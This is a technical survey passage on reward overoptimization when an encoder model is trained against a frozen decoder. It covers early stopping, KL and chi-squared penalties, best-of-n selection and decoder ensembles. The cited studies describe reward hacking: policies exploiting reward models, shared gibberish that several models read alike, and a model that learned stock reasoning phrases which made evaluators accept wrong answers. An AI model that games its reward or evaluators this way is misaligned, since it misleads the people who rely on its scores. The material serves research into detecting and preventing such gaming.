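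*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that the more accurate of two judges can be the worse reward. The study trained language models to judge which of two stories was better. On a fixed test set, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with a larger reference judge more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the verdict-only judges led to higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. In the main setting, the model trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the model trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. The cause is uncertain, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently and the reference judge that assigned the ratings was itself a model. Still, a developer choosing between two decoders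 would do better to run a short training trial with each than to compare their accuracy on human captions.

### Where the analogy fails

One difference is the information bound described earlier. An encoder with a high average score on the true state must still be transmitting information, even if people can no longer read it, whereas a policy that overoptimizes its reward model may end up giving worthless answers. The analogy is closer for decoder rewards that lack this bound.

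The scores also have different limits. An encoder can gain no more than its decoder's initial loss, so the pressure to find stranger messages fades as the score improves. Reward-model scores have no such ceiling, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments they kept rising roughly in line with √KL. Both of their curves also fall without limit, whereas people who understand nothing can still guess, and with three images they will be right a third of the time. The curves could therefore at best describe the region around an encoder's peak.

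No published study appears to have fitted either curve to a decoder. The closest evidence comes from activation explanation, where the decoder was also trained. It suggests that human benefit may have no single peak, because the best stopping point depended on what the auditor wanted to know. After the first 100 updates in Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, scores on two tests fell, as described earlier, and the explanations stopped getting better at revealing a blogger's age or whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. But for most of training they kept getting better at revealing a word that the model had learned to conceal and at naming a concept that the researchers had injected into its activations.

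Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that benefits and harms grew together. They reran the standard training on three open models and had a separate language model answer questions from the explanations alone. To check that it was using specific details, they measured how much higher its log-probability for the right answer was after reading the correct explanation than after reading the explanation of a similar text with a different answer. The difference rose from 0.6–1.1 nats before reward training to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates. Over the same training, unsupported claims and writing defects increased, and an index of the two correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. A developer therefore has to choose a measure before looking for its peak,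 because stopping early would suit someone who needs every claim to be true but would give up some of the improvement in answering questions.

### A stopping procedure

The procedure is to plot the training decoder's score and an outside score against KL, and to stop where the outside score levels off. The outside score should come from people if possible, and otherwise from a held-out decoder. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* used a similar held-out check, splitting its preference data in half and training one reward model on each half. It then trained a policy against one model and used the other only to evaluate the policy. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the evaluation model's score was lower. The researchers caution that the two models may share some failures, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than divergence.

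Before any reward training, the developer can run a small pilot. The developer draws, for example, 1,000 messages per state from the reference policy, uses the training decoder to choose the best of the first 10, 100 and 1,000, and tests how well a held-out decoder reads each choice. If the held-out decoder's success stalls while the training decoder's score climbs, fairly ordinary messages can already exploit the training decoder. The training score at which the stall begins is also a rough warning level for the later run, because the relation between proxy and true score was similar for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Choosing among fewer messages keeps the encoder closer to ordinary language. The rerankers that did well with people in the caption experiments chose among 20 captions, which limits the KL to ln 20, or 3.0 nats.

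The developer estimates KL at each checkpoint from a sample of the encoder's current messages. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so checkpoints at equal intervals of training are about equally spaced in √KL. The encoder should describe the same set of held-out states at every checkpoint.

Here is an invented run, with 2,000 test states and the share of targets that each decoder picks correctly.

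| KL from the reference policy (nats) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training decoder | 73% | 78% | 83% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| Held-out decoder | 72.0% | 76.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 76.0% |

The gap between the decoders grows from the start, but the held-out decoder keeps improving up to 9 nats, so the gap alone is no reason to stop. Yang, Guo and colleagues make the same point about AI judges in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). They trained a model to give medical answers that a weaker judge would score highly, and had a stronger judge grade it every 20 updates. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's rose to 72%. A consistently generous judge would raise its own scores by a constant but would not make the other judge's scores fall, so Yang and colleagues treat the divergence as the sign of exploitation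 and ignore the size of the gap.

Each outside score is noisy, so one bad checkpoint could be chance. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose stopping after two consecutive declines and keeping the best checkpoint. In their simulations, this rule caught 99% of the runs that were overoptimizing and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Waiting for the training loss to flatten caught only 38%, and stopping every run at a fixed point interrupted 65% of the healthy ones. Because the simulated runs had a clear peak built in, real ones will probably be harder to classify. The rule saved 24% of the planned computing time with a check every 5% of the run, but less than 1% with a check every 30%.

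In the invented run, the second decline comes at 25 nats, and the checkpoint at 9 nats scores best. The checkpoint at 4 nats scores only half a point worse, which is within the standard error of 0.9 points, and its encoder has moved less than half as far in KL. The earlier checkpoint is the better choice because both of Gao and colleagues' curves are flat near the top and overshooting does more harm than stopping short.

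People should then read messages from that checkpoint, from the one at 9 nats and from the reference policy. If they do no better with the chosen checkpoint's messages than with the reference policy's, the held-out decoder probably shares the training decoder's misreadings, and the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint or replace the decoder. The KL at which a run peaked can guide only later runs that use the same decoder, training method and kind of state.

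## Keeping the encoder near ordinary language: KL penalties and restricted choices

Stopping early limits how far the encoder moves from ordinary language by ending the run. A KL penalty limits it during training, by lowering the reward as the encoder moves away from its reference policy. For each state s, the encoder then maximizes

average of r(s, m) − β KL(π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s)),

where r is the decoder score, π is the encoder's distribution over messages and π₀ is the reference policy's. The coefficient β is the price of each nat. With β = 0.1, a move of 5 nats pays only if it raises the score by more than 0.5.

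### The optimum of the penalized objective

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀), so the objective is the average of r − β log(π/π₀) over the encoder's messages. This equals β times the average of log(π₀ exp(r/β)/π). Let Z(s) be the sum of π₀(m|s) exp(r(s, m)/β) over all messages, and define

π\*(m|s) = π₀(m|s) exp(r(s, m)/β) / Z(s).

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows line by line that the objective then becomes β log Z(s) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). Z(s) does not depend on the encoder, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum.

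*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets π₀ as a prior and exp(r/β) as evidence. When r is log q(s|m), the evidence is q(s|m) raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the optimal encoder follows Bayes' rule, choosing each message in proportion to its probability under π₀ times the probability the decoder then gives the true state. At β = 0.1, the decoder's probability is raised to the tenth power, as if the same evidence were counted ten times.

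The objective also limits how far the encoder can move from the reference policy. A trained encoder should do at least as well on the objective as the reference policy, whose KL is zero. The decoder's loss can fall by at most its initial value, so the KL can be at most that value divided by β. If the initial loss is 0.7 nats and β is 0.1, the limit is 7 nats.

In practice, training may end well short of the optimum, partly because common algorithms optimize only approximations of this objective (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026).

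### Computing the penalty token by token

Training code estimates the KL penalty from sampled messages, because there are too many possible messages to sum over. The log-probability of a message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The code therefore runs the encoder and the reference policy over the same message, subtracts the reference policy's log-probability from the encoder's at each token, and adds up the differences. It then deducts β times the total from the decoder score. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) use this form of the penalty in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*.

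Suppose, as before, that the encoder has gone from writing "the red circle" 20% of the time and "the red shape" 80% to the reverse. For "the red circle", the first two tokens add nothing to the difference in log-probability, and the last adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. At β = 0.1, this lowers the reward by 0.139. For "the red shape", the difference is −1.39, so the reward rises by 0.139. The KL divergence is the average difference over the new encoder's messages, which is 0.83 nats.

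The effect of a given β depends on how the code computes the penalty and the reward. If the code averages the token terms instead of adding them, the penalty on a 100-token message shrinks a hundredfold. Multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten. Other transformations of the reward can also change its weight relative to the penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a logarithm to their reward, and informal tests suggested that removing it slowed training but gave noticeably better writing at the same reconstruction quality.

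### Rare messages and numerous messages

In the two-state example, nonsense scores 0.095 nats higher than the plain word. At the optimum, the odds of choosing nonsense over the plain word equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(0.095/β).

If the reference policy writes the nonsense string once in a million messages, the string becomes as likely as the plain word when 0.095/β = ln 1,000,000 = 13.8, which gives β = 0.007. If there are 10,000 such strings, all equally rare and with the same effect on the decoder, they make up 1% of the reference policy's messages. Together they become more likely than the plain word once β falls below about 0.02.

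| β | Share of nonsense, one string | Share of nonsense, 10,000 strings |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0003% | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.0007% | 6.4% |
| 0.02 | 0.01% | 54% |
| 0.01 | 1.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.007 | 45% | 99.99% |

The optimum depends on the combined probability of all the odd messages that the decoder favours, so doubling their number has the same effect as doubling the probability of each. Strings too rare to ever show up in a sample can still dominate the optimum if there are enough of them. This is more likely with longer messages, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings.

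A weak decoder needs a larger β. If the decoder gave the true state a probability of only 0.50 after the plain word, instead of 0.90, nonsense would gain 0.68 nats, and the thresholds for β would rise to about 0.05 for one string and 0.15 for 10,000 strings.

A KL penalty that suppresses nonsense usually still allows useful changes, because they involve messages the reference policy already writes. Suppose the reference policy writes "the red circle" 20% of the time, and that message scores 0.64 nats higher than "the red shape". At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes "the red circle" 99.3% of the time. At β = 1, it does so only 32% of the time, so a developer can also set β too high.

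### Choosing among samples from a frozen model

A stricter method lets the encoder choose only among n messages from a frozen language model, as the rerankers in the caption experiments did. Best-of-n sampling picks the message with the highest decoder score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula given earlier for its KL, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper limit. For n = 20, the limit is 2.05 nats. It is close to the true value when the model rarely writes the same message twice in n attempts. If the model has only two equally likely messages, the KL never exceeds ln 2 = 0.69 nats, however large n is.

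Beirami and colleagues also give the exact probability that best-of-n picks a message. It is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the share of the model's messages that score no higher than this one and G is the share that score strictly lower. F − G is the message's original probability, so its new probability can be at most n times as large. This cap holds however highly the decoder scores the message, which is the main advantage over a KL penalty. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* also warns that weighting by exp(reward) can make an output with a very high reward common even if it was originally rare. It favors a quantilizer, which aims for a high percentile of past rewards. Sampling at random from the top 5% of messages would likewise raise any message's probability at most twentyfold.

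With n = 20, the single nonsense string has at most a 20-in-a-million chance of appearing among the samples. But at least one string from the group of 10,000 appears 18% of the time, and the decoder then scores it higher than the plain word. With n = 1,000 this happens almost every time, so the restriction protects readers only if n is much smaller than the number of samples it usually takes to draw any string from the group.

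However, the encoder cannot send a good message that the model did not write. If 10% of the model's messages are good, 20 samples will include no good message 12% of the time, and this rises to 82% if only 1% are good.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured this effect for image generation by comparing a reward-trained image model with repeated samples from the original model on 398 new prompts. For the four-fifths of prompts that did not specify a position, a person looking through up to three images from the original model found a correct one about as often as the trained model produced one in a single attempt. For prompts such as "one object left of another", people found a correct image among eight from the original model for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. The original model failed all 128 attempts on 20 prompts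 that the trained model solved at least once, and with 1,024 attempts it solved only half of those 20.

The measured gap between reranking and reward training depended on the judge. A vision-language model picked the best of 16 original images, and people judged its picks to be 5.5 and 6.5 percentage points worse than the trained model's images in two checks. In the first check, an automatic judge of the same kind as the picker measured no gap, because it accepted many of the picker's mistakes. A detector similar to the one that had supplied the training reward measured a gap almost twice as large as people did. A developer comparing the two methods should therefore use a held-out decoder that is unlike both the one that picks messages and the one that supplies the reward.

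Sampling also requires extra compute for every message. Bhatnagar estimates that after about 134,000 prompts, the extra compute used to choose the best of 16 samples would equal 1,000 GPU-hours of reward training.

### Fluent messages with a shifted meaning

A KL penalty discourages improbable wording, but a code can consist entirely of probable sentences. Suppose two images both show Mike with a hat, standing by a tree. The reference policy writes "Mike has a hat" half the time and "Mike is by the tree" half the time, whichever image is the target. By accident, the frozen decoder assigns 90% probability to the first image after the hat sentence and 90% to the second image after the tree sentence.

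The encoder can now send the hat sentence for the first image and the tree sentence for the second, although a person who reads either one still has to guess. This raises the encoder's average score from −1.20 to −0.11. Its KL is only ln 2 = 0.69 nats, compared with 13.8 nats for always sending a one-in-a-million string, so at β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.03 against a gain of 1.10.

Raising β doesn't solve the problem. Even at β = 1, the optimal encoder follows the decoder's accidental reading 90% of the time. At β = 5 it still does so 61% of the time, and the penalty prevents nearly all useful learning. The share of "the red circle" is then 22%, barely above its starting point.

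The penalty also preserves the reference policy's faults. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested which of an encoder's initial habits reward training removes. In one experiment, every description used for supervised training ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reward training removed the sentence in fewer than 100 updates, probably because it took up part of a 150-token limit without helping the decoder. Reward training was much less effective at removing false claims. In the run that started from deliberately false descriptions, the share of plausible claims rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%.

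Making the explanations true therefore requires a separate reward. Bazzani and Mossing added a language-model judge that rewarded claims it could verify and penalized false ones. After 500 updates without the judge, 50 updates with it made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the explanations became less sensitive to concepts injected into the activations. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

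### High scores at almost no KL

The penalty can fail more severely if the reward has no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL below ε. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. The theorem applies to text generation if the reward depends only on the finished text.

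The proof shifts a little probability to extremely high rewards. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is x⁻³ for large x, so the chance of a reward above 1,000 is one in a billion. Raising that chance to one in a thousand increases the average reward by at least 1 and adds about 0.013 nats of KL divergence. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in a million also increases the average by at least 1, but adds only about 0.00003 nats. If the chance of a reward above x were e^(−x) instead, either shift would add about 1 nat.

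If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and true quality is light-tailed, a policy's true quality approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as its KL approaches zero, even if its reward grows without limit. The heavy tail also makes Z infinite for every β in the formula for the optimum.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this extreme failure, so a log-probability score rules it out because it cannot exceed zero. But a reward that subtracts a second decoder's log-probability grows without limit as that decoder's probability approaches zero.

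They also tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. A search for high-reward strings found one to which the language model assigned such a low probability that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

Light tails alone are not sufficient for safety. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit when quality and error are both light-tailed, but their proof also assumes that error is independent of quality and that quality has no upper limit. They suspect that Gao and colleagues still observed overoptimization because error and quality were not independent. Independence also fails in the two-state example, where the strings decoded with the most confidence are unreadable to people.

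### Chi-squared penalties

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/π₀ − 1 over the encoder's messages. When a message becomes much more common, its KL term grows with the logarithm of π/π₀, while its chi-squared term grows with the ratio itself. The difference is largest for messages that are rare under π₀ but that the encoder uses occasionally.

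| Change in the encoder | KL | Square root of chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| "The red circle" goes from 20% to 80% | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| A one-in-a-million string goes to 1% | 0.08 | 10 |
| A one-in-a-million string goes to 50% | 6.2 | 500 |
| "Mike has a hat" goes from 50% to 100% | 0.69 | 1 |

Under KL, the penalty for using the strange string 1% of the time is a tenth as large as the penalty for the useful change to "the red circle". Under the square root of chi-squared, it is almost seven times as large. Neither measure gives a large penalty for the shifted meaning of "Mike has a hat".

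The proposal comes with a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward on the reference policy's outputs, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. If ρ is positive and the new policy never produces an output that the reference policy could not, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)).

This suggests a penalty of λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.8, that factor is 0.6, so an encoder with √χ² = 10 is certain to have improved only if its proxy score has risen by more than six standard deviations. The result protects against a decline but does not guarantee an improvement.

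For language models, the measured advantage of chi-squared over KL is small. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. With the best coefficient for each method, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty gave 9.16. The gap of 0.13 between chi-squared and KL is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27. Chi-squared varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and tended to be less sensitive to the choice of coefficient, which may matter more in practice than the difference in medians.

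The evidence for chi-squared penalties in general is mixed. Çağatan and Akgün could not reproduce the results of a different chi-squared method, by Huang and colleagues, which trains on a fixed set of preferences, though that failure doesn't bear directly on the experiment above. The chi-squared estimate is also noisy. In the table's second row, nearly all of the chi-squared comes from 1% of the messages, and a batch of 100 would contain none of them 37% of the time. Setting λ by the formula also requires ρ, which for an encoder means testing a sample of the reference policy's messages on people.

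### Entropy bonuses and the size of the KL budget

Rewarding entropy, or variety in the output, also regularizes training and needs no reference policy. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r/α), where α is the size of the bonus, with no π₀ term. In the two-state example, each of the 10,000 nonsense strings would be more likely than the plain word at every α. An entropy bonus is therefore the wrong choice for an encoder that should stay readable, because it doesn't favor ordinary language over nonsense.

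Çağatan and Akgün compared a KL penalty with an entropy bonus by training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts. Models trained with the entropy bonus quickly overoptimized at a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty. A tenfold lower rate stabilized the smallest model, but that model did just as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized with every bonus they tried, even at a learning rate 20 times lower than the one that worked with the KL penalty. As a model drifts, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus rewards outputs more as they become less probable.

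The workable amount of KL also differed between model sizes. With an entropy bonus, the KL of the smallest and largest models grew steadily without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at similar values. With a KL penalty, the largest model trained stably while its KL stayed small. Gao and colleagues had found that two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL, so it is unclear whether the workable amount depends on size. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, and the 2.8-billion model's odd behaviour could be chance. A developer still has good reason to choose β again after changing the encoder's size.

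### Choosing β

The developer can estimate a starting value for β from the reference policy's messages, using the decoder's average loss on them, L, and the share of them that look garbled, P. Nonsense could become the most likely output when β falls to roughly L/ln(1/P). With a loss of 0.7 nats and a share of 1%, this is 0.15, and a sweep might use 0.5, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.015. The estimate is crude because it assumes that the decoder reads every garbled message perfectly.

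Each value of β then gets its own run, ideally two with different random seeds, on the same states and with the same reward scale. Some developers instead fix a target KL and adjust β during training to stay near it, in which case they should sweep the target. Every run needs regular checkpoints and the stopping procedure described earlier, because a penalty doesn't replace that procedure. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties increased proxy reward at a given KL but not true reward, so they often achieved little more than stopping at that KL would have.

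To choose β, the developer compares the best checkpoint from each run by its score with a held-out decoder or with people. The training decoder's score is useless here because it will usually be highest at the smallest β. If the scores for two values of β differ by no more than the sampling error, the larger value is safer.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why a score may not improve with training, and each calls for a different response. The states may not contain the information, in which case changing β won't help. The encoder may still be learning to report the information, in which case a smaller β or a longer run could help. Or the reward may favour other information. A larger β or an earlier checkpoint might then preserve what readers need, but changing the reward would address the cause.

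Before choosing β, the developer should have people read messages from the reference policy and from the encoders trained with the best two values. If the held-out decoder does better with the smaller β but people do better with the larger, the developer should choose the larger and check the smaller-β messages for shifted meanings. The developer should repeat the sweep after changing the decoder, the message length or the scale of the reward.

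## Using several decoders instead of one

A KL penalty makes a decoder's misreadings harder to reach but doesn't remove them. Requiring several decoders to decode each message correctly removes the reward for most misreadings, because a message that one decoder happens to decode confidently usually produces a different output, or no clear output, from the others. How well this works depends on how different the decoders are.

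### Why decoders disagree about odd messages

Decoders trained on correct captions all learn the same meaning for "the red circle" because the captions determine it. If a token never appears in the captions, a small decoder's interpretation of it depends on the decoder's random initialization, so the interpretation varies between decoders.

Suppose five decoders assign the true state probabilities of 0.99, 0.50, 0.02, 0.60 and 0.40 when given the nonsense token from the two-state example. Given the plain word, each assigns the true state 0.90. An encoder trained against the first decoder alone gains 0.095 nats by switching to the nonsense token. If the reward is the log of the average probability across all five decoders, it is ln 0.502 = −0.69 for the nonsense token and −0.11 for the plain word, so switching lowers the reward by 0.58 nats.

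Wang and colleagues built ensembles of this kind by training each decoder on separate data, with different random starting weights, and averaging the decoders' probabilities. They also tried dropout, a substitute that needs less compute. It runs one decoder several times, each time with a random tenth of its units switched off, and averages the results.

The confidence comparison used three sets of messages with different shares of caption vocabulary: real captions (100%), messages from an encoder trained against an ensemble (51.6%) and messages from an encoder trained against a single decoder (0%). Dropout barely reduced the single decoder's overconfidence on the messages without caption words. The ensemble was much less confident on them, though the comparison favours it somewhat because the encoder that produced them was trained against a single decoder.

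Wang and colleagues then trained encoders against 1, 10, 20 and 30 decoders, using the 51,000-token vocabulary. As the ensemble grew, the gap in accuracy between training decoders and held-out decoders closed, and the encoder still did well in new games. The share of its tokens that came from the captions' vocabulary rose from 1% with one decoder to 48.4% with 30. Neither more dropout passes nor higher dropout rates had these benefits, probably because every pass uses the same underlying weights, so an unfamiliar token keeps nearly the same accidental meaning.

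Even with 30 decoders, half of the tokens did not appear in the captions, and the encoder often repeated the ones that did. Counting tokens also doesn't check whether the words fit the picture. Wang and colleagues therefore compared word vectors as well, and the distance between the messages and the true captions fell from 13.0 to 10.4. When they compared only the first word of each message, which removes the effect of repetition, the distance fell only from 8.7 to 8.5. The ensemble clearly produced messages that other decoders could read, but the evidence that it produced good English is weaker, and the study had no human participants.

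### Ways to combine the scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for combining reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets how much disagreement lowers the score. All three can also be used to combine decoders' scores. Another option is to average the decoders' log-probabilities, so that a very low probability from one decoder lowers the combined score more than it would if the probabilities were averaged.

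The table shows the result of applying each rule to the example, expressed as a probability. The last column is for a different nonsense message, to which all five decoders give 0.95.

| Rule | Plain word | Nonsense the decoders dispute | Nonsense they all accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decoder alone | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.502 | 0.95 |
| Mean minus variance (λ = 1) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
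| Mean of log-probabilities | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Every combination rule rejects the disputed nonsense but scores the accepted nonsense above the plain word. All five decoders give the accepted nonsense 0.95, so the variance is zero, the minimum equals the mean, and no calculation on the scores can show that it is nonsense.

The choice of rule matters when most of the decoders misread a message. If four of them give 0.99 and the fifth gives 0.02, the mean is 0.80, which is higher than the score for a plain word that they all read at 0.75. The minimum prevents this, but it also lets a single decoder's low score rule out a message. If one decoder never learned "crimson" and gives 0.30 where the others give 0.95, the minimum is 0.30, compared with a mean of 0.82, and the encoder learns to avoid a good word.

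The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. The variance of probabilities cannot exceed 0.25, so λ = 1 is a mild penalty. But the log-probabilities of the five disputed readings have a variance of 1.9, so the same λ would dominate the reward.

None of these rules weakens the guarantee against empty messages. The mean of several decoders' probabilities is itself a probability distribution over the states, so the information bound applies to it. The other rules never give a higher score than the mean.

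### What ensembles of reward models achieved

Most of the evidence on combination rules comes from reward models. Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments with ensembles of five small reward models, trained on the same comparisons but with different random seeds. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

With best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. There was no overoptimization when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking their minimum or by penalizing their variance, but taking their mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

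Under reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. The reward models also disagreed more as training went on. With clean labels, the variance among their scores almost tripled when the policy was trained on the mean score, but grew only slightly when it was trained with the variance penalty, so training on the mean had moved the policy towards answers that only some reward models scored too highly.

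Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference data. They pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, so they could compare ensembles built from a single pretrained model with ensembles whose members each came from a different one.

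On ordinary test data, the reward models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, their mean accuracy on pairs of summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their scores differed more on summaries chosen by optimizing against one of them. When one reward model was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, the gain measured by other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy was 89% as large as the gain it measured itself. For models fine-tuned from other copies, the figure was 76%. Reward models with a common pretrained base therefore share some errors, which makes them less useful together in an ensemble.

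Varying the pretraining seed also gave better results. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting policy's in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model was used to choose it, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% with one that varied the pretraining seed. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, which did slightly better than the conservative rules at this size. Using the minimum with varied pretraining seeds gave 88.3%, so the advantage that Coste and colleagues found for conservative rules doesn't always hold.

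Exploitation remained even when the reward models in the ensemble were pretrained with different seeds. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness raised the share of answers written as lists from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these features. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data. Optimization moves the policy far from that data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction.

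### An alternative that needs only one reward model

In some later experiments, an ensemble did worse than a single reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize posts. The table shows how often a larger gold reward model scored its summaries higher than human-written ones, averaged over three runs.

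| Training | Win rate at the end |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 15.7% |
| One reward model | 21.0% |
| Three smaller reward models, with a penalty for disagreement | 6.1% |
| One reward model, with fragile updates weakened | 60.0% |

One summary from the ensemble-trained model consisted mostly of the word "help". Full-sized reward models did no better than the three small ones, giving 5.9% in a single run.

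The successful method asks how easily a small error in the reward model could reverse an update. The direction of an update depends only on whether the answer's reward is above or below its group's average. Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move the answer to the other side of the average:

Δ = |reward − group average| / distance of the answer's features from the group's average features.

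They then multiply the update by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two answers both score 0.5 above average, one with ordinary features at a distance of 1 and the other with unusual features at a distance of 5. Then Δ is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With ε = 0.2, the ordinary answer's update is multiplied by 0.6 and the unusual answer's by −1, so training makes the unusual answer less likely despite its high reward.

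Much of the gap between 21.0% and 60.0% comes from damage late in training. The run with one ordinary reward model reached 55.8% at its best checkpoint, so stopping there would have recovered most of the difference. The method also collapsed when the KL penalty was very small. Its advantage varied between models and tasks. With a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, the method scored 66.0% on summaries, compared with 66.9% for ordinary training and 59.6% for the ensemble. On general instructions, the same model scored 48.6% with the method and 26.9% with ordinary training.

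The idea should carry over to a frozen decoder, since an encoder's updates also depend on whether a message scores above its group's average. It adds almost no computing time and needs no extra decoders. But it protects only against errors that a small change in the decoder would correct, because a misreading that is firmly built into the decoder has a large Δ and passes the test.

### Nonsense that many models read alike

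Wang and colleagues' decoders learned language only from their training captions, so their interpretations of unfamiliar tokens were close to independent. Pretrained language models have much of their training text in common, and two lines of work show that they also share interpretations of strings that look meaningless to people.

*RLPrompt* (2022) used reinforcement learning to find short prompts that make a frozen language model perform a task well. The best prompts were often gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", which helped a model rewrite sentences with a different sentiment. Many also worked on models not used in the search. Two-token prompts found with a medium-sized GPT-2 let a large RoBERTa model classify film reviews with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for prompts found with RoBERTa itself, even though GPT-2 predicts the next word and RoBERTa fills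 in blanks. Prompts transferred less well from large models to small ones. Restricting the search to fluent prompts lowered performance on the rewriting task.

A prompt that helps a model choose between "good" and "bad" needs to carry little information. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled strings that carry the content of a whole sentence, which is closer to the encoder's task. They started from the sentence's words in shuffled order, mixed with exclamation marks. At each step they tried replacing single tokens and kept the string that gave the original sentence the highest summed log-probability under two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. This sum is the decoder score for an ensemble of two.

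They then gave the strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked them questions about the content. The facts were about invented entities, so the models could not answer from memory.

| Text given to the five other models | Questions about invented facts | Simple mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 98% | 88% |
| Optimized strings | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |

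The shuffled text shows how much the models can work out from the words alone, and optimization added about 26 points to that in both tasks. People could probably recover something too, because fragments of the original words remain in the strings, but Duan and colleagues did not test this.

If an encoder found such strings, adding GPT-4o to its ensemble would not stop it from using them, and a held-out decoder from another model family would show only a moderate gap. But an encoder that starts from ordinary English and learns by sampling may never find them, because this search used the models' gradients and started from scrambled text.

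Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw a weakness shared by several evaluators emerge during reinforcement learning. They trained a model on school mathematics problems, and its reward was the average log-probability that four evaluators gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" The evaluators came from different model families, and one was the model being trained. Accuracy improved at first and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, just as it had with a single evaluator. The model had learned stock phrases of reasoning that made most evaluators answer "Yes" even when the answer was wrong.

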